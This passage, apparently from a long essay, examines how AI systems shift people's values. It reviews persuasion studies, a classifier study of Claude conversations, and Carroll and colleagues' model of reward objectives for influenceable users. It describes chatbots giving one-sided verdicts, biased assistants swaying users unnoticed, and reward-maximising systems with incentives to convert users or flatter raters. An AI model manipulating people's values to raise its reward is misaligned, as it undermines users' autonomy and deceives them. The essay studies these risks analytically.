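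AI influence most clearly resembles teaching when the subject is conspiracy theories. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in such theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Questions about conspiracy theories usually have a right answer, and the chatbots were arguing for it. The trials show that chatbots can correct people's mistakes when they are instructed to argue for the truth, but most questions about values have no comparable right answer that a chatbot could be instructed to argue for.

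This persuasion may not last. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation only minutes after it ended. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that only 14% of the AI's original effect remained when researchers contacted participants again later. In the part of that study about charity, neither the AI nor professional fundraisers detectably affected a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

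AI can also influence people without arguing with them. Rahman and colleagues describe experiments in which people wrote about a public debate with the help of an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Afterwards, their attitudes leaned the same way. Most didn't realise that the assistant had influenced them, and warning them about its bias didn't help. The interactive assistant also had more effect than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. One possible reason is that people work out what they think partly from what they have said or written, as Strandberg's Swedish participants seem to have done. Of everything described here, this looks most like manipulation, because people are defending a view in their own words and it feels like theirs.

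These results show whether people's opinions changed, and sometimes whether the change lasted, but not what people thought of the change after a full explanation of how it came about. Someone can keep an opinion for months only because they never found out where it came from.

### Looking for distorted values in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful influence in ordinary use by running AI classifiers on 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs inaccurate, their value judgements inauthentic, or their actions out of line with their values. A value judgement is inauthentic if it doesn't reflect the person's own values. In their example, someone correctly sees that a forest is ecologically important, but a conversation with an AI system pressures them,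 without their realising it, into thinking that economic needs should come first.

A transcript rarely shows what a person's own values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. For values, this means that a user hands moral judgements over to the AI. In severe cases users did this systematically, with remarks such as "I only trust your ethical guidance". Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations were severe in this way. The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which showed at least moderate potential for distorting beliefs, values or actions. Users typically asked whether they were in the wrong, and Claude gave a verdict, often that a partner was "toxic" or "manipulative". Users rarely pushed back.

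The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. They found false beliefs that users had adopted in 0.048% of conversations and actions that users came to regret in 0.018%. Some people had sent a message that Claude had drafted to a partner or relative, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me". In the 1.5 million conversations, they found no confirmed case of distorted values. (A separate collection of conversations that users had rated must have contained some, because the paper reports that users rated such conversations less favourably than average.)

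A conversation counted as a confirmed case only if the user took on a value or moral stance from the AI and later in the same transcript expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the AI's influence. The classifier's instructions also list signs of legitimate development: the user pushes back, arrives at a position that fits their deeper commitments, feels clarity or relief, and says "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me".

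This test can detect clumsy influence, but it misses the worst cases, where the influence succeeds and leaves people with no regrets. If a chatbot had done to Elsa what the cult did, her transcript wouldn't count as a case of distortion.

Even people who have regrets would seldom show up in the data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claude had distorted the user's values in 1,500 of these conversations, and that one in 2,000 of those users later realised it and returned to the same conversation to complain. The researchers should then expect 0.75 cases on average, so finding none would be unsurprising. Regretted messages are easier to detect because the sender may get an angry reply within the hour, while people who have started to care about the wrong things get no similar signal.

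The signs of legitimate development are also unreliable. Relief is one of them, but Maya felt it after one-sided advice. People will say "I've decided" if they don't notice that an AI system has changed their mind, and "you convinced me" can come from someone honest enough to credit a good argument. Moral learning is often uncomfortable. A man who realises during a conversation that he has been unfair to his sister for years might well feel worse about himself and resent the chatbot for a while.

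The test does stop researchers from treating every change of mind as damage. Sharma and colleagues also warn that finding no cases doesn't mean there were none. They compare unnoticed cases to the way people can "lose themselves" in a relationship and realise only years later. They recommend interviewing users, which their own study didn't do.

### Asking people once they know everything

An experiment could put the question to people directly. It might go like this:

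1. Before any conversation, participants say how much loyalty to friends should count against fairness to strangers, in several everyday cases. They explain their answers in writing and say what kinds of influence they would find acceptable.
2. The researchers randomly assign each person to one of four chatbots. One pushes towards loyalty, one pushes towards fairness, one sets out both sides as well as it can, and one talks about something else. The direction doesn't depend on where the person started, so drift towards the middle affects every group alike.
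3. Two weeks later, participants give their current views, on new cases as well as the old ones, and try to recall their original answers.
4. A random half of each group then learns everything. They see their original answers, the chatbot's instructions, and a conversation in which a chatbot argued the other way. The rest see only their original answers for now, because a reminder of an old opinion can itself sway people.
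5. In private, everyone says where they stand now and whether they are glad of any change. Those who know the instructions also say whether they accept how it came about. The researchers ask again a month later and then tell the remaining participants everything.

Because chance decided who got which chatbot, the loyalty and fairness groups would have had about the same views on average without the pushing. Let $G$ be the gap between them at the end. The researchers can compare the gap among people who know everything with the gap among those who don't:

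$$\text{share that survives disclosure} = \frac{G_{\text{told}}}{G_{\text{not told}}}.$$

If the gap is 0.8 points among people who don't know about the influence and 0.2 among those who do, only a quarter of the influence remained. The rest depended on people not knowing about it or not having heard the other side, as one would expect from manipulation.

Suppose instead that the gap stays at 0.8 and nearly everyone in both groups says they endorse their new view. Then people who started out alike would sincerely endorse different values because of a random draw. Each group might have grasped something real about loyalty or fairness, but their endorsement alone couldn't show that, since they would have endorsed whichever side they were assigned.

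Neither result would be conclusive by itself. Warning people about biased writing assistants didn't undo the assistants' influence, which suggests that people may keep a view they would rather not have even after learning what influenced them. Others may drop a good idea out of anger at being tricked. Asking again after a month gives the anger time to fade, and the group that heard both sides shows how people react to disclosure when there was no trick.

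The experiment would need about 3,200 people, about as many as Velez and colleagues recruited. Each of the four chatbots would have an informed and an uninformed group, and each of these eight groups would need about 400 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups.

Such a study would also have to stick to fairly mild values. Researchers shouldn't secretly push people to lose their faith or have children, and a result about loyalty between friends might not hold for a priest's faith. To study deeper changes, they could look for people who have already changed their minds over months of conversation with an AI system and are willing to reread those conversations with someone who can point out what the system left out. Maya, for example, could reread hers and see that the system's replies included no questions about her father.

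## What an AI system would do under each standard

Maya's adviser gave her one-sided advice because its developer had trained it on users' ratings. The developer could try to train it on what Maya endorses instead, but would then have to choose a standard, such as what she valued before the conversation or what she values afterwards. A standard that works for judging a past change may be dangerous as a goal, because training pushes a system towards the plans that best meet its goal. If the goal is Maya's approval, one such plan is to change her into someone who approves. So is any standard of endorsement safe as a goal for a system that can itself change the person?

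*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and four colleagues, introduced the reward function $R_\theta(x)$ for a person whose standards $\theta$ can shift. These standards include anything that affects how someone evaluates events, such as beliefs and moods as well as values. The model has five parts: the situations that can arise, the standards the person could hold, the actions open to the AI system, a reward function for each set of standards, and the probabilities of the next situation and the person's next standards. The system's actions can affect both.

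Carroll and colleagues assume that all of this is known in advance, including how each action would change the person. Real developers would have to estimate it, but better predictions won't fix a standard that goes wrong even with perfect knowledge.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural outlook. Each showing scores −100 by his natural standards, even if he is a conspiracy theorist at the time, and 100 by a conspiracy theorist's standards. For simplicity, let doing nothing score 0 by both.

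Suppose there are $H$ steps, numbered from 0 to $H-1$. Let $x_t$ be what happens at step $t$, $\theta_t$ the standards Bob holds at that step, and $\theta_H$ the standards he ends up with. The system could maximise any of these totals:

$$\text{real-time reward} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(x_t),$$

$$\text{initial reward} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(x_t),$$

$$\text{final reward} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(x_t).$$

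If Bob starts with his natural outlook and the system shows him conspiracy theories at all five of five steps, the totals are

$$\text{real-time: } -100 + 4 \times 100 = 300,$$

$$\text{initial: } 5 \times (-100) = -500,$$

$$\text{final: } 5 \times 100 = 500.$$

Doing nothing scores 0 on all three. A system that maximises real-time or final reward therefore converts Bob and keeps him converted, while one that maximises initial reward leaves him alone.

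Final reward, which corresponds to letting later approval decide, restricts the system least. Converting Bob scores 100 even with a single step, because his original objection isn't counted. Under real-time reward, each self judges only its own part of the person's life. Bob's objection counts once, so the system gains by converting him only if there are at least three steps.

Someone who believes in adding up well-being over time might reply that Bob is better off converted, if the numbers are right. If Bob had hated the prospect enough before his conversion, he could have scored the first showing below −400, and the system would have left him alone for all five steps. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop adjusting them.

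Real-time reward can favour a change that both selves oppose. In another of the paper's examples, the unchanged person scores inaction at 5 per step and influence at 0, while the changed person scores them at 25 and 20. Over five steps, real-time reward is highest, at 85, if the system influences the person four times and then stops. Doing nothing earns 25. Yet the unchanged person prefers inaction throughout by 25 to 5, and the changed person prefers it by 125 to 105. The system changes the person only because the changed person uses bigger numbers. The same problem of scales affected Pettigrew's weighted totals.

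Some training methods already resemble these objectives. Recommender systems that learn by trial and error to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings given after raters have read its whole answer is closer to final reward, and it can encourage the chatbot to flatter raters or hide information from them. These comparisons are loose, partly because training data mixes many people in many states of mind.

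### Derek the reluctant poet

Initial reward protects Bob only if he starts with his natural outlook. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system's best plan is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he lapses. Asking him about his values from time to time may not help, because he could ask for more conspiracy theories.

A system that serves someone's initial values can still have a reason to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show by adapting a case of Parfit's. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it. By his initial standards, the best plan is to turn him into a poet and keep him at it, even though he loses 10 points per step by the standards he then holds. The plan would be the same if his misery were a thousand times worse, because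 his later scores don't count.

A defender of earlier values can argue that Derek knew he might be unhappy and wanted to write anyway. That would justify some encouragement, but it is much harder to believe that it would justify an assistant that kept encouraging him to write no matter how long he had wanted to stop.

Derek fares no better under final reward. The assistant's best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop encouraging him. He goes back to being an ambitious man who doesn't write, and he approves of all the poetry. His approval is sincere, and he gives it from the outlook he had before the assistant interfered. But he hated nearly all of the life he now approves of. Someone who relies on later approval would need to ask Derek during those years as well as after them.

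### Planning less far ahead

A system that considers only the next step has no reason to upset Bob now so that he will be enthusiastic later. This suggests training systems to be *myopic*, meaning that they do whatever scores best immediately by the person's current standards.

Carroll and colleagues prove a result that supports this in a simplified setting with two possible sets of standards and a change that nobody can undo. If the changed person would give higher long-run average scores than the unchanged person ever could, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the change. For example, a system that plans several thousand steps ahead will accept a one-off loss of 1,000 points to gain one point per step.

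But short-sighted systems also influence people. A myopic recommender serves clickbait, which gets a click today but leaves users disillusioned with later recommendations. A more far-sighted recommender might not, and YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. Myopia doesn't help Derek either, because at the outset he wants to be a poet. No planning distance is safe in general. In one example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influencing the person is the best plan for systems that look 6 to 15 steps ahead, but not for systems that look fewer or more steps ahead.

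It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose Finley's recommender looks myopic because it picks one video at a time, choosing the one after which it predicts Finley will watch longest that evening. If its developers keep retraining it on the results, its predictions come to include the extra viewing that comes from changing what Finley wants to watch next. If those predictions are accurate enough, it will choose much as a system that planned the whole evening would.

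Myopic reward is the closest of these objectives to stepwise endorsement because it scores each step by the person's current standards, regardless of where the steps lead. An AI system with this objective would not warn the estate agent who approved each small increase in his dishonesty.

### The eight objectives side by side

The paper compares eight objectives in all. The table shows what each implies for Derek, and for Bob if he starts with his natural outlook. The comparisons with philosophical views are rough because the objectives score what happens, while most of those views are about how someone's values changed.

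| Objective | Standards that score each step | Similar view | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at that step | Each self judges its own time | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Earlier values decide | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Later approval decides | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step |
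| Myopic reward | Those held now, with no planning ahead | Stepwise endorsement | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have held without the system | The cause of a change decides | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, but the system may not alter how they develop | The cause of a change decides, applied strictly | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
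| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Idealisation | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to hold | All selves must agree | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

*Natural shifts reward* allows for growing up, since it judges a plan by the values the person would have developed without the system. But Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant, so those values still favour making him a poet. *Constrained real-time reward* prevents this by ruling out any plan that makes the person's values develop differently from how they would have without the system. This also rules out good teaching, so Jane, who might never have come to love music on her own, would get no help from such a system.

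*Privileged reward* requires someone to have identified the correct values, as coherent extrapolated volition would if it worked. Even then, maximising those values doesn't guarantee that the person keeps them. Suppose the young Russian's socialism is correct, and his estates would be worth far more to the peasants if a ruthless businessman ran them for a few years before the document took effect. A system that served his socialist ideals might then turn him into that businessman.

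Carroll and colleagues say a system has an *incentive to influence* someone if every one of its best plans makes that person's values develop differently than if it had done nothing. Unlike the commenter on Ammann's essay, they count side effects, because a recommender's accidental changes affect Finley just as much as deliberate ones.

### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective in the table, ParetoUD, to allow influence only when it is clearly welcome. Let $V_\theta(p)$ be the total score that plan $p$ can be expected to get if the standards $\theta$ judge every step. A plan is *unambiguously desirable* if

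$$V_\theta(p) \geq V_\theta(\text{doing nothing}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ the person could come to hold.}$$

If several plans pass, the system discards any plan that is worse than another by some standards and better by none. This rule extends Pettigrew's proposal that a nudge should have the person's approval both before and after it. The rule never compares one self's numbers with another's, so they don't need a common scale.

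The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The system can persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would then prefer the chosen career to the other, but would rank staying undecided last both before and after either choice. So the system may encourage either career, though the rule doesn't determine which.

Most cases are less convenient because a single objection blocks a plan. Bob's natural self objects to any plan that shows conspiracy theories, so the rule permits only inaction. The rule selects inaction in four of the five examples for which the paper tabulates results.

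The rule also gives a veto to selves who may never exist, whose preferences Bykvist would leave out. Oddly, the more kinds of person a persuasive system could turn someone into, the more vetoes there are. If a tutoring system could make a child despise books, it would have to check whether the book-hating version of the child would object before teaching the actual child to read.

Universal agreement can also be too weak a standard. ParetoUD would allow the nudge into parenthood because both of the woman's selves favoured it, even though it left her with a life she valued less.

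Doing nothing isn't always neutral. If a system could help Elsa leave the cult, her devoted self would prefer it to do nothing, so under the rule she would stay. A recommender has to show something, so it is unclear what doing nothing would mean in its case. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and acknowledge that this is somewhat arbitrary.

### Diana on the couch

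Each objective is based on who scores the outcomes, which leaves out something most people care about. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even when she is tired and won't welcome it.

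Carroll and colleagues model Diana's case and Bob's with the same mathematics, giving both the same scores and the same effects for each action. Any objective that uses only these scores and effects must therefore give the same recommendation in both cases. Yet many people would say that the trainer may nudge Diana but that nobody should convert Bob. If they are right, no such objective can get both cases right.

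This seems to be the paper's most important result for the question of endorsement. Someone who thinks each step must be something learned would ask whether Bob's new beliefs correct a mistake. Someone who thinks endorsement depends on the process of change would ask whether Diana can switch the trainer off. The model includes neither fact. A developer could add them, for instance by letting people score both what happens to them and how their standards change, an extension Carroll and colleagues suggest. But the developer would then have to decide which ways of changing deserve a good score, or leave that to Bob, whose opinion about it may also change.

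*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about people whose moral judgements shift between rounds of questions. Whether an AI system should follow their earlier or later answers depends on why the answers changed. The later answers may deserve more weight if people have thought further, but if they are only answering inconsistently, a developer should use methods that tolerate noise. The answers alone may not show which has happened.

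### Acceptable help without a best answer

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct objective for an AI system serving a person whose values can change. Developers can limit the system to help that the person would endorse both before and after any change, which often means not helping, or they can decide that some kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong.

They are nevertheless cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other without a theory of changing selves. A friend can persuade Diana to go for a run without deciding whether her tired or her energised self has authority. Similarly, societies hold elections despite proofs that no voting method has every property one would want.

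The comparison with friends is encouraging, but it leaves out important differences. A friend who pushes Diana too hard will see that she is upset, and she can complain to other friends. An AI system may deal with millions of people and have training that rewards it for pushing. Tomašev and colleagues add that people are more likely to trust a system that is more strongly aligned with them, and so to let it shape their values. Even if a developer could solve the problem of changing values, it might earn more by ignoring the solution.

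Later research addresses parts of the problem. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models a recommender that treats users' tastes as fixed while its recommendations change them, which lets researchers study unplanned influence. Kanwal and Tran use the changing-reward model but object that such work overlooks the different layers of what people value.

A more basic disagreement is whether AI systems should aim to satisfy anyone's preferences at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who include Carroll, argue that a system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people with a stake in it have negotiated and agreed on. For Diana's trainer, such standards might allow two nudges a week, forbid shaming her, and require it to stop when she says so. The trainer would then work within those limits instead of trying to maximize total preference satisfaction, which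 it could increase by changing her.

Negotiated standards are a more promising way to get acceptable help than another formula for combining the values of a person's earlier and later selves, and they fit how people already treat teachers and doctors. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, which may act as a tutor, a trainer and a confidant in one afternoon. The people negotiating the standards may also have spent years talking to such assistants, which could have partly shaped their idea of acceptable influence.
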